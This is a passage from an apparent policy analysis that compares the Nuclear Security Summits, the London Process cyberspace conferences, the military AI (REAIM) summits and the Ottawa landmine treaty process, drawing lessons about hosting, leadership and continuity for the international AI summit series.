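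Both accounts are well informed, since CSIS drew on interviews with diplomats and Holgate was the American ambassador in Vienna at the time. Holgate had also helped choose the guests, so she had some reason to play down the damage. However, her essay does list resentment of the summits' exclusivity among the reasons they fell short of their participants' hopes. The guest list seems to have made the handover harder, but inviting everyone would not have settled disputes that already divided the participants.

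CSIS argues that inviting more countries would have done little harm, because the most substantial promises came through gift baskets, which needed no consensus. This argument is fair for the pledges but weaker for the communiqué, which was already hard to negotiate among about 50 governments.

### Russia leaves

In October 2014, Russia was the only one of the 53 participants to skip a planning meeting for the final summit. *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting* (Reif and Horner, 2014) reports its stated reasons. Russia said that governments had carried out most of their promises and that the summits had nearly exhausted their agenda. It also complained that previous hosts had a privileged role in drafting, and that small working groups were writing guidelines for international bodies with much larger memberships. In January 2016, a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman accused the summits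 of imposing the "opinions of a limited group of states", according to RFE/RL's *Russia Won't Attend Nuclear Security Summit In Washington*.

The previous hosts were the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, so Russia was objecting to something like a troika, which countries outside it can see as exclusive.

Russia's military intervention in Ukraine earlier that year had already damaged its relations with Washington. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Plans Nuclear Summit Boycott*, Samore said that nuclear security had become "a victim of geopolitics". Kenneth Luongo, a former adviser at the US energy department, dated Russia's retreat from nuclear security cooperation to 2013, when it insisted on a smaller replacement for the programme through which the United States had helped to secure Soviet-era weapons. But as the Hudson Institute's *Russia US Nuclear Cooperation Implodes* points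 out, cooperation had survived earlier quarrels over missile defence and Georgia. So Ukraine was probably the main reason for the open break, even if Russia was already losing interest.

American leadership made the series more vulnerable to such a break. Tobey writes that Obama's personal appeal helped at the beginning but had become a liability by the end. A government that had fallen out with Washington could show its displeasure by boycotting Obama's project. According to CSIS, more varied leadership would have helped, and the South Korean and Dutch hosts should have had more freedom to shape their meetings. The Americans had offered Russia the second summit, but Russia did not host it.

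Governments already expected the 2016 meeting to be the last, so Russia's boycott did not end the series. The other 52 countries attended. By then many participants were tired of the summits. Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, who had attended four summits with four different Belgian leaders, compared the mood to that of tourists who have already seen the sights. Obama, who had founded the series, was also becoming less committed. Weeks before the final summit, he asked Congress for 24 percent less money for nuclear security cooperation than it had provided the year before. His administration argued that many projects were complete and that work in Russia had ended.

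Governments had also declared in 2014 that they had met the four-year goal for civilian material. The United States may therefore have stopped partly because it considered the job done, so the end of the summits is an unclear test of what happens when a leader loses interest. India promised to host a related summit in 2018, on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, but did not (Roth, 2024, *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*).

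### An initiative with two leaders

The United States and Russia co-chaired another project on the same subject, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which Presidents Bush and Vladimir Putin launched in 2006. *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, a history kept by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how the project grew from 13 countries to 90. A state could apply to join by endorsing a set of principles, and other members, beginning with Spain, took turns coordinating the technical work.

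Russia stayed in this initiative when it left the summits. The Arms Control Association reported that an American and a Russian official co-chaired the initiative's meeting in the Netherlands in June 2016, less than three months after the summit that Russia boycotted. In 2019 the members confirmed both countries as co-chairs for another four years. In the speech *Nuclear Security*, Ford (2019), a senior official in the first Trump administration, called the initiative a rare bright spot in relations with Moscow.

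In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the initiative paused all its official meetings. According to *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (Holgate, 2025), the two countries could no longer lead it together. Shared leadership had kept Russia involved for about eight years after it withdrew from the summit preparations, but it also allowed a dispute between the two leaders to stop the initiative's work. The summits had one main leader and had been able to go ahead without Russia.

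One weakness of the comparison is that the initiative mostly organised workshops and exercises for specialists, and such low-profile work might have survived the 2014 crisis whoever led it. The initiative's replacement, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism, has no Russian co-leader. Romania and the United States organised its November 2024 meeting in Bucharest, which drew participants from 63 countries (Laili, 2025, *Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism (Global FTPRNT)*).

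### Five institutions and a contact group

The summits' organisers had always intended to strengthen existing institutions. At the last meeting, leaders adopted action plans to support five of them: the United Nations, the IAEA, the police organisation Interpol, the Global Initiative, and the Global Partnership, a group of donor countries that began in the G8. The plans contained 137 commitments, by Tobey's count. A summit could not give these bodies orders, so each country promised what it would do as a member of them.

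By 2018, Interpol was running three projects that supported its plan, and the Global Initiative had held more than ten workshops and exercises. But Roth found that many of the plans were still incomplete in 2020. The Global Partnership has since shifted its focus towards chemical and biological threats.

Forty countries, Interpol and the UN formed the Nuclear Security Contact Group, where the sherpas were supposed to keep meeting at least once a year. Canada led it first, then Jordan, with Hungary and Argentina next in line. The group was open to countries that had not attended the summits, which addressed one of the complaints about the guest list.

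The group became less active within a few years. Ford admitted in 2019 that progress had been slower than the United States had hoped, and warned that members of such groups can assume attending is enough. By early 2020, the group was struggling to find new leadership. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) reports that it became dormant during the pandemic, and Holgate described it as "moribund" in 2025.

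The contact group declined even though the United States had not withdrawn, which complicates the strong form of the claim about leading states. Under a president of the other party, the United States was still helping to draft the group's statement of commitments, and several smaller countries had led the group or agreed to. But American support now came from an assistant secretary of state rather than the president, whose involvement had made other leaders act.

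The IAEA's conferences were the most important successor to the summits. The first ministerial conference, in 2013, drew 34 ministers. That number rose to 47 in 2016 and a record 53 in 2020, so high-level interest did not collapse as soon as the summits ended. But ministers brought fewer pledges than leaders had brought to the summits, and the conferences relied on consensus.

In May 2024, governments at a conference failed for the first time to agree on a final declaration. Diplomats told Roth that Iran had objected to language promoting gender diversity, which every other government was ready to accept. Australia and Kazakhstan, the co-presidents, issued their own statement, and more than 70 countries supported it. Because the statement didn't need Iran's consent, it could include provisions that consensus would have ruled out, much as a gift basket could. It also endorsed another conference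 in 2028.

Most of the information circulars that began as gift baskets have attracted few new members. Neakrase identifies three that still produce results, each led by one or two governments: Belgium and the United States on insider threats, Britain on transport, and Norway on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium. This supports the idea that joint promises need someone to keep them going. But the 2014 pledge to apply the IAEA's guidelines has faded even though all three summit hosts sponsored it, so having a sponsor at the start was not enough.

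### What the end of the summits caused

The most direct effect of ending the summits was the loss of a deadline. In March 2016, Cann and colleagues warned that countries would no longer feel pressure to keep their promises before the next meeting. The first test was the IAEA conference that December. American diplomats spent months trying to persuade governments to bring new pledges to it and largely failed, according to Holgate. This was before the pandemic and more than five years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so neither can explain the failure. The contact group was also struggling before the pandemic.

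Even in this case, the cause of the decline is uncertain. Roth writes that attention to nuclear security had peaked several years before the end of 2016 and that countries were already making fewer commitments. The summits may have ended partly because interest was falling, in which case a fifth meeting might have shown the same decline.

Worsening relations between the great powers better explain the loss of cooperation with Russia, which had the world's largest stock of nuclear material. In 2014, while the summits were still running, Russia announced that it would sign no new contracts for American-backed security work at its sites. By January 2019, cooperation had "almost completely lapsed", according to the Belfer Center's *Project on Managing the Atom Releases New Report* (2019). More summits would probably not have prevented this, since Russia had stopped attending them. The same rivalry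 also halted the Global Initiative.

Most later measures of nuclear security show a decline, but the decline has several causes. By 2023, half the countries with weapons-usable material had regressed on measures meant to reassure others about their security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's index. Before the pandemic, the IAEA carried out five or six peer reviews of countries' nuclear security arrangements a year. The pandemic suspended the reviews, and in 2024 there were only three. The agency pays for most of its nuclear security work from voluntary contributions, and both the money and the number of donors are shrinking. The second Trump administration has cut the US programmes that once paid for much of the international effort.

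Only two countries have eliminated their weapons-usable material since 2016. The easiest removals came first, so the low number does not necessarily show a failure to continue the summits' work. Holgate notes that the remaining owners of civilian material are unwilling to give it up, face technical obstacles, or both. A summit might still persuade an unwilling government, but it can do little about a reactor that has no suitable replacement fuel.

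### Gains that lasted

Holgate argues that many of the summits' achievements were irreversible, even though global attention has waned. Ukraine is the best example. It finished removing its highly enriched uranium in March 2012, two years before Russia's first intervention and ten years before the full-scale invasion, so the uranium was no longer in the country when the fighting began.

Holgate attributes some of the decline to success, since governments had permanently removed many of the risks that once attracted attention. This is convincing for uranium that has left a country, but less so for guards, training and peer reviews, which need continued funding and make up a large part of the 935 commitments. New material can also replace the old. She reports that France has significantly increased its production of plutonium, and that Iran has enriched uranium to levels with no credible civilian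 use.

The amended treaty is the other lasting gain, and unlike the summits, it has rules for calling further meetings. The IAEA had to call a review conference five years after the amendment took effect, and a majority of the parties can request more. The first conference met in 2022, soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and still agreed on an outcome document by consensus. A majority then asked for another, which is due in 2027.

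## The London Process on cyberspace, 2011 to 2017

The London Process was a series of cyberspace conferences where officials, companies and campaign groups discussed how states should behave online. They met five times between 2011 and 2017. People who followed the series expected a sixth conference in 2019, but no government hosted one. The series ended without a decision to stop, unlike the nuclear summits, which governments expected to end with the 2016 meeting.

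The format was much like that of the AI summits. Britain started the series, a different government hosted each conference, and there was no treaty or permanent staff. In *Foreign Secretary opens the London Conference on Cyberspace*, the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told the first delegates that this was not a traditional summit between governments, since companies and civil society were there too. Twelve years later, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* described the Bletchley meeting as "more a conference than a summit".

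| Conference | Attendance | Host's theme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, November 2011 | Over 700 people from 60 countries | Principles for behaviour in cyberspace | Chair's statement |
| Budapest, October 2012 | About 700 experts from 60 countries; nearly 20 leaders and ministers | Trust and security, freedom and prosperity | British centre to advise other countries |
| Seoul, October 2013 | 87 countries; 43 ministers and vice-ministers | An open and secure cyberspace, with help for less prepared countries | Seoul Framework, agreed by participants |
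| The Hague, April 2015 | Ministers from 21 countries | Freedom, growth and security | Chair's statement; Global Forum on Cyber Expertise |
| New Delhi, November 2017 | Close to 4,000 people from 124 countries, by the hosts' count | "Cyber4all", or digital inclusion | Chair's statement in place of a declaration |

### Rules of the road

In a February 2011 speech in Munich, *Security and freedom in the cyber age*, Hague offered to host a conference on acceptable behaviour in cyberspace. About thirty international organisations already had cybersecurity on their agendas, but he found the debate fragmented. He suggested seven principles, including acting lawfully and proportionately, keeping the internet open to the free flow of ideas, and fighting online crime together.

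His conference was also a response to Russia and China, according to IDSA's *Destination India for Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*, a brief from an Indian defence think tank. The two countries wanted national sovereignty to be the basis for governing cyberspace, and in 2011 they joined two Central Asian states in proposing their own code of conduct at the UN. Russia and China still took part in the London Process.

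A chair's statement is the host's own summary of a meeting, so nobody else has to agree to it. In his statement from London, *London Conference on Cyberspace* (2011), Hague reported strong support for several of his principles and no appetite for legally binding agreements. David Fidler, a law professor at Indiana University, saw the gap between the interest in the conference and its outcome as a sign of trouble, according to *London Conference reveals 'fault lines' in global cyberspace and cybersecurity governance* (2011). But in *London Conference on Cyberspace concludes*, Hague told reporters that the participants had created "an unstoppable process" and thanked Hungary and South Korea for agreeing to host the next two conferences.

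Governments disagreed in Budapest about how to set rules for cyberspace. In CircleID's *The London Process Arrived in Budapest*, the internet governance scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter reports that a Russian security official asked for a binding treaty. The Chinese foreign ministry's legal adviser welcomed the idea of rules but offered five principles, beginning with "cybersovereignty", and said the UN was the best place to write the rules. Hague, in *Foreign Secretary speech at the Budapest Conference on Cyberspace*, rejected a treaty as cumbersome and hard to enforce. Kleinwächter left unsure what the conference series was for, since other bodies were already discussing every topic on its agenda.

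Britain did start something practical in Budapest, where Hague announced £2 million a year for a centre that would give countries independent advice on protecting their networks. This kind of help, which diplomats call capacity building, became a theme of the Seoul conference a year later.

South Korea drafted a text before its conference, and participants discussed and agreed on it there. This Seoul Framework was probably the closest the series came to a negotiated result. Citizen Lab (2013), a Canadian research group that sent two fellows, reported the highest attendance so far. But the conference took place a few months after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had exposed mass surveillance by the United States and Britain. IDSA thought the leaks distracted from the effort to reach agreement. They probably also made it harder for those two governments to urge others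 to keep the internet free.

Britain, which had founded the series, was still helping to steer it in Seoul. It presented a paper there on the next steps, *UK Contribution to the Seoul Conference on Cyberspace*, and said it was working closely with the two later hosts, Hungary and South Korea. The three countries formed something like an informal troika.

### The Dutch take over the work

The next conference was eighteen months away, and IDSA saw the longer gap as a sign that the series was losing momentum. In that time, the Dutch government appointed a former foreign minister, Uri Rosenthal, as special envoy, put four ministries jointly in charge, and budgeted €15 million. That is more than twice what Switzerland expects to spend on the main event in Geneva, although the Dutch figure may cover more of the preparation.

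Thirteen preparatory events took place around the world, some with support from Switzerland, South Korea, Britain and Germany. The organisers also brought 110 civil society representatives to the conference. No earlier host in the series had done this much work, and Britain was no longer the main contributor.

The results were modest for the effort. Russia and China sent few people besides diplomats already posted nearby and some Chinese academics and technical experts. The Dutch had renamed the series the Global Conference on Cyberspace, and the chair's statement (2015) reaffirmed that existing international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. It also listed possible rules for further discussion, such as not obstructing the civilian teams that respond to cyberattacks.

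The statement welcomed Mexico's "willingness" to host the fifth conference in 2016 or 2017. Mexico later said it could not, for reasons that remain unclear, and India took its place. IDSA, which called the series "moribund" before India stepped in, noted in January 2017 that India had less than a year to prepare, while the Dutch had had two years. It recommended naming future hosts well in advance.

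### New Delhi without a declaration

India attracted more participants than any earlier host. *ICANN Participation in Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (Kamel, 2017) repeats the hosts' figures of 124 countries and 33 ministerial delegations. *GCCS2017* (2017), by Global Partners Digital, a British group that works on human rights online, reports 26 ministers and credits India with bringing in governments from the developing world. The number of countries had more than doubled since London, but Seoul had the most ministers, if its count of ministers and vice-ministers is comparable.

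India had planned to issue a Delhi Declaration on behalf of all participants. It showed a draft to a few governments, then gave up and issued a chair's statement instead. Lea Kaspar, the director of Global Partners Digital, attributed this partly to a lack of consensus among governments. She spoke three weeks later at a review session of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy. The session's transcript, *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017), is the best record of what participants thought went wrong.

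The Global Conference on Cyberspace's statement, *GCCS 2017* (2017), is mostly about using digital technology for development, and it praises Indian programmes such as Digital India and Skill India. It mentions norms for states only as one of several new challenges. The phrase "human right" occurs only once, in a passage about people with disabilities, although Global Partners Digital found no references to human rights at all. The Hague statement had a whole section on freedom and privacy.

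Attendance grew while the texts became weaker, at least after Seoul. The wider guest list may have caused some of this, but a UN group of government experts had also just failed to agree on cyber norms in June 2017. After failing in that small group, governments were unlikely to reach agreement in a conference of 124 countries.

The Indian organisers also had their own problems. Chinmayi Arun, whose university centre in Delhi was an official partner, told the review session that preparations had been open and well run until decision-making apparently changed hands. Local groups then found they couldn't get in. Olaf Kolkman of the Internet Society, a technical and advocacy body, thought the Dutch had avoided such trouble by involving several ministries from the start.

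Sunil Abraham, who ran an Indian research centre, complained that his government had used the conference to showcase its online public services, which he thought no other government had come to see. Kolkman partly disagreed, because hearing about India's economic and social problems gave him useful context for the security debate.

Although the declaration failed, smaller groups agreed on texts in New Delhi. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which the Dutch had launched in 2015, adopted a plan for capacity building, according to the Council of Europe's *Delhi Communiqué on Capacity Building* (2017). At a side event, an independent commission of experts called on states not to damage the "public core" of the internet, the basic systems that everyone depends on. EFF, an American digital rights group, thought this was the week's most interesting contribution on norms.

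### Why no sixth conference followed

After New Delhi, nobody knew who would host the next conference. Kolkman (2017), in *Reflections on a Global and Cyber heavy week at GCCS and GFCE*, addressed his advice to a "yet unknown next host". At the review session, one participant asked whether there was any process for selecting hosts, and nobody described one. There seems to be no public record of any government being asked to host a sixth conference, offering to host it, or refusing. It is therefore uncertain why the series ended, and the explanations below are partly guesswork.

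The lack of a handover procedure made it easier for the series to end. Kaja Ciglic of Microsoft said at the session that a new government took over every two years with almost no overlap, so each one had to learn everything from the beginning. But there had never been a procedure, and until then there had always been another host, even after Mexico withdrew. Governments had probably become less willing to volunteer.

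Some attendees had also lost interest. Deborah Brown of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, asked the session whether there would be another conference and whether anyone should care. Another speaker wanted to give the series one more chance and blamed bad luck, including the American Thanksgiving holiday, which kept US participants away and discouraged other governments from coming. Some American officials must have come, however, because Kamel reports a meeting with them in New Delhi.

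Competition from the UN is another plausible cause. Carnegie Endowment (2020) listed two UN groups on cyber norms, several industry coalitions and the Paris Call, a French initiative. A UN working group open to every member state discussed the subject from 2021 to 2025. In July 2025 it agreed on a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, according to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*. Hague had told governments in 2011 that their occasional talks needed to become "a permanent activity". Governments now have permanent talks at the UN, where China had wanted the discussion all along.

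The UN talks can't be the whole explanation. RUSI's *UN Norms* reports that they began 21 years before the working group finished, which makes them older than the London Process. The conferences had supported the talks, and the talks' collapse in June 2017 should have made an alternative forum more valuable. Instead, ECFR's *The UN GGE is dead* reports, the American homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, announced that the United States would work with smaller groups of like-minded partners and make bilateral agreements. A conference open to everyone was of little use for either plan.

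Governments were still willing to use informal diplomacy. *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* (Sukumar, Broeders and Kello, 2024) argues that states still avoid formal multilateral cooperation on cybersecurity, even as attacks become more sophisticated. But a government with its own ideas could start a separate initiative, as France did with the Paris Call, and get more credit than it would for hosting the sixth meeting of a series Britain had started, so the private reward for hosting, in Olson's terms, had probably fallen.

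Britain and the Netherlands, which had done the most for the series, put their effort elsewhere. The Dutch concentrated on the Global Forum. Britain kept its capacity-building centre and eventually began the Pall Mall Process with France on the much narrower subject of commercial hacking tools. techUK's *Offensive cyber industry invited to share views* (2025) reports that the process was consulting the industry on guidelines in December 2025. Britain evidently still wanted to lead on cyberspace, but not through a general conference.

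The case gives only limited support to the strong claim about leading states. The series survived Britain's smaller role after 2013 because the Netherlands took on most of the work, and it ended when no third government did the same. But the conferences had become less useful by then, which may be why the leading states moved on.

### The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise

The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) is the main part of the London Process that still exists. It began with 42 members: 29 countries, seven companies and six intergovernmental organisations. According to the GFCE, it now has more than 260 members and partners. Partners are expert organisations that a member has endorsed.

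The forum began as a Dutch project. The Dutch government later set up a foundation for it, with an international board that included Rosenthal and Kolkman and was led by Christopher Painter, a former American cyber diplomat. According to the GFCE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the foundation allowed the forum to accept money from several donors, which its earlier structure had prevented. Governments and other donors can now pay for the secretariat and the core activities. The forum also looks for sponsors and has prepared a package for them covering 2025 and 2026 (GFCE, 2025).

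The secretariat is the contact point for members. The forum's money also pays for an online library on capacity building, travel for countries that could not otherwise attend its meetings, and small projects such as workshops. When no sixth London Process conference took place in 2019, the GFCE held its annual meeting at the African Union in Addis Ababa, with five working groups on the themes agreed in New Delhi. Since 2025 it has had a steering committee of members and partners. The foundation's plan for carrying out the committee's guidance, GFCE (2025), includes tasks, performance measures and two reviews a year. The conferences never had anything comparable, and Access Now's *A Policy Maker's Guide to the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017) complained that their human rights commitments had not been satisfactorily implemented.

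The forum even has its own conference series on capacity building. Switzerland hosted the second conference in Geneva in May 2025. A host still has to volunteer each time, but the organisers already have staff, members and a record of the previous conference.

In early 2026 the United States, a founding member, announced that it was leaving the forum, according to HSToday's *White House to Withdraw From Global Forum on Cyber Expertise*. It is too soon to know how much this will affect the forum. A Dutch withdrawal would be a harder test of whether it can survive losing a leading member, because the Netherlands did more than any other country to build it.

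The forum has not continued the original purpose of the London Process, which was to agree on how states should behave. Its subject is easier, because a government can accept help with its networks without accepting anyone's view of sovereignty or free speech. South Korea added this subject as a sixth theme to the five discussed in London. It lasted longer than the others, although the original subject may suffer when a host widens the agenda.

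### The hosts compared with those of the AI summits

Britain, South Korea and India have hosted both series, in that order.

| Meeting | Cyberspace host | Months since the last | AI host | Months since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Kingdom, 2011 | | United Kingdom, 2023 | |
| 2 | Hungary, 2012 | 11 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom, 2024 | 6 |
| 3 | South Korea, 2013 | 12 | France, with India, 2025 | 9 |
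| 4 | Netherlands, 2015 | 18 | India, 2026 | 12 |
| 5 | India, 2017 | 31 | Switzerland, due 2027 | 16 |
| 6 | None | | United Arab Emirates, due 2028 | |

The gaps between meetings grew every time in both the cyberspace and AI series. Both series began with a security problem that worried the British government and shifted towards inclusion and development under India. India had roughly a year to prepare for each meeting it hosted, but it had also co-chaired the AI summit before its own. Its AI summit also produced a declaration that 90 countries endorsed, though it required very little of them.

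The AI summits have hosts for their next two meetings, which some people find reassuring. The London Process also had its next two hosts at its first conference, but by its fourth it had only Mexico's expression of willingness, which came to nothing. The Swiss commitment is firmer than Mexico's was, with dates and funding already settled, while the Emirates' summit is further off. The cyberspace conferences suggest that it is a warning sign when a series stops finding hosts early, which has not happened to the AI summits so far.

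Throughout the London Process, China argued that the discussion belonged at the UN, but it has endorsed the main declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. It has less reason to stay away from these summits because they did not begin as an answer to a Chinese proposal.

Companies attended both series, but they had less to offer in the London Process because its main subject was the behaviour of states, and only governments could promise to restrain their hackers. Ciglic recalled a panel in New Delhi on protecting essential services at which five companies each gave a sales pitch. AI companies build the systems that governments at the AI summits are worried about, so the hosts could get safety commitments from 16 companies in Seoul without waiting for governments to agree, although many companies later fell short.

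The cyberspace conferences also had no equivalent of the International AI Safety Report or the network of testing institutes. Matthew Shears of Global Partners Digital proposed at the 2017 review session that work continue between conferences to keep up momentum, according to Digital Watch's *Unpacking the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017). The AI series has had such work almost from the start, so officials have a reason to want another summit, where they can present their results to ministers. But the GFCE found that it could hold its own meetings, and the AI institutes could do the same.

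## The military AI summits and leadership by middle powers

The Netherlands and South Korea each hosted a conference in the London Process, and in 2023 they started their own summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). It covers the software that armed forces use to find targets and advise commanders, and weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. No superpower has hosted a REAIM summit, so the series is a good test of whether middle powers can keep a summit series going.

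| Summit | Hosts | Text | Attendance | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | Call to Action | About 2,000 people | Nearly 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain | Blueprint for Action | 1,952 people from 96 countries | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
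| A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | Pathways to Action | 85 states | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Nairobi, 7–8 April 2027 | Kenya | Still to come | | | | |

Governments can sign these texts after a summit ends, so the counts depend on the date. Only 35 states signed during the A Coruña summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The later official list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names. The number of signatories has therefore fallen by about a quarter since Seoul, which is less than the first reports suggested.

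### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Call to Action was modest and had no legal force, and both the United States and China endorsed it. Russia had no chance to endorse it because the organisers did not invite Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, as Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) explains.

Government representatives at the summit described the Seoul text as more action-oriented, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) argues that China probably refused to endorse the text for strategic reasons. India and Israel attended without signing. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, told DW that moving too fast carried a high risk of putting many countries off.

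Hosting also brought South Korea a private benefit. Its companies promoted their products to international visitors in the lobby of the summit hotel, according to the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By co-hosting, Britain kept the promise of support it had made in the Downing Street Accord.

The third summit was due in the second half of 2025 but took place in February 2026. The text it produced has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, and training for operators. Governments would share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security".

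Worsening relations between the United States and Europe are a more likely cause of the lower support in A Coruña than the text's greater demands. Demanding more of members reduces participation in the model by Stone and colleagues, but the Seoul text had also asked for more than the first one without losing signatures overall. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports delegates saying that uncertainty about transatlantic relations had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that governments lost momentum during the delay. At least 28 of the 45 endorsers are European, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are missing, possibly because all four rely heavily on American protection against Russia.

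### How the founders kept the work going

The A Coruña summit ended without a next host, and some people expected it to be the last. Kenya volunteered four months later. It had already hosted the first African consultation in June 2024, co-hosted the Seoul summit that September and hosted a second consultation in August 2025. Representatives from 17 African countries took part in the consultations, according to the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026).

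The founders used these regional meetings to involve more governments, and one of the meetings' organisers later hosted a summit. The London Process had no similar way to prepare new hosts. The meetings were less effective at winning signatures, since only four African states endorsed the A Coruña text.

After the first summit, the Netherlands also set up an expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM, which published its final report in September 2025. The A Coruña text included two of the commission's five core recommendations, which were to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. It left out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks governments were wary of the resources that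 new bodies would need.

The military AI summits have continued, but there is little evidence that they are gaining momentum. They still have no permanent staff, even though their own experts recommended something close to a permanent body. RSIS (2025) had already warned that the Seoul text lacked any structure for carrying it out, and suggested that each of the five co-hosts lead a working group. The summits also have nothing like the progress reports that governments brought to the Nuclear Security Summits.

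The founders' third project was a resolution at the UN General Assembly. The first version, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI systems. A committee of all UN member states approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*).

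The founders have proposed a resolution every year since. The United Nations adopted the 2025 resolution by 167 votes to 5. China voted in favour, but the United States, which had supported the first resolution, joined Russia in voting against, arguing that deciding the future of AI at the UN violated national sovereignty. The UN adopted a third resolution in autumn 2026, according to the South Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

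The resolution has far more support than any of the summit texts, but voting for it commits a government to less, because it mainly asks for reports and further talks.

REAIM is one of the clearest cases so far of the middle form of the claim, that a few states do most of the work. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits, hosted the first two and sponsored all three resolutions. Both continued the project after changes of government, in the Netherlands in 2024 and in South Korea in 2025.

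An American initiative on the same subject did worse. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit, and Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal agreed to help lead the work. The endorsing states held their first full meeting in March 2024 and set up three working groups. The project stopped after the incoming Trump administration paused American efforts (Harjani, *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, 2026).

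The two initiatives began at the same meeting, which makes the comparison unusually close, but it is only one pair. The middle powers may have been steadier partly because military AI matters less to their defence plans, so a new government had less reason to change its policy.

### What the UN talks have become

The second resolution led to the first UN meeting on military AI, a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva in June 2026. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), they agreed on little except that more talks would be useful. Russia opposed any binding measures, and the United States did not attend.

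Most governments there wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every member state. China supported the idea. Russia said it could accept a dialogue if all the major powers took part and decisions required consensus, which would let any one of them block a result. It called the REAIM summits "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions. It had made similar complaints about the Nuclear Security Summits.

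China has refused the last two summit texts but supports the UN process. The United States boycotted the UN talks but, according to Just Security, has not rejected the summits in the same way. The Netherlands and South Korea keep some contact with both countries by running both tracks. Two tracks also mean more meetings for small foreign ministries, which already struggle to follow UN working groups on cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons.

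UNIDIR opened a permanent centre on AI, peace and security during the June talks. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, had helped to fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre planned to launch a forum on military AI in October, though Geiss was vague about what it would do. The centre cannot negotiate for governments, but it could keep records and expertise if the summits stopped.

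The founders also had to consider older UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members agreed on a text defining these weapons in September 2026. According to anonymous sources cited in Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the last 15 hours and removed wording that required the systems to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner.

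In November the members committed to developing regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that American and Russian opposition left open whether the rules would be binding. When every country has to agree, those with the most advanced weapons can weaken the rules during negotiations.

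### The landmine ban

Thirty years earlier, in May 1996, members of the same convention tightened its restrictions on anti-personnel landmines but did not prohibit them, which disappointed governments that wanted a ban. Canada then brought supporters of a ban together outside the convention.

The process took fourteen months:

1. In October 1996, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa with 50 governments as full participants. On the last day its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. He had warned very few of them beforehand.
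2. Austria wrote the draft, and governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997. Germany hosted a meeting on verification in April.
3. In Brussels in June, 97 governments signed a declaration in favour of a full ban, to be negotiated from the Austrian draft.
4. Norway hosted the negotiations in Oslo in September. The rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so no single government could block the treaty.
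5. In Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, 122 states signed. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

The great powers were free to join, but the group refused to wait for them. Russia and China stayed outside the treaty. In Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean Peninsula, and did not sign when the other delegations refused. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that had lobbied governments throughout, shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams.

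Canada set the deadline, and Austria drafted the text. Koremenos defines leadership by control of the drafts, so Austria was as much the leader as Canada. Neither role required a large army or economy, so this is good evidence for what Young calls entrepreneurial leadership.

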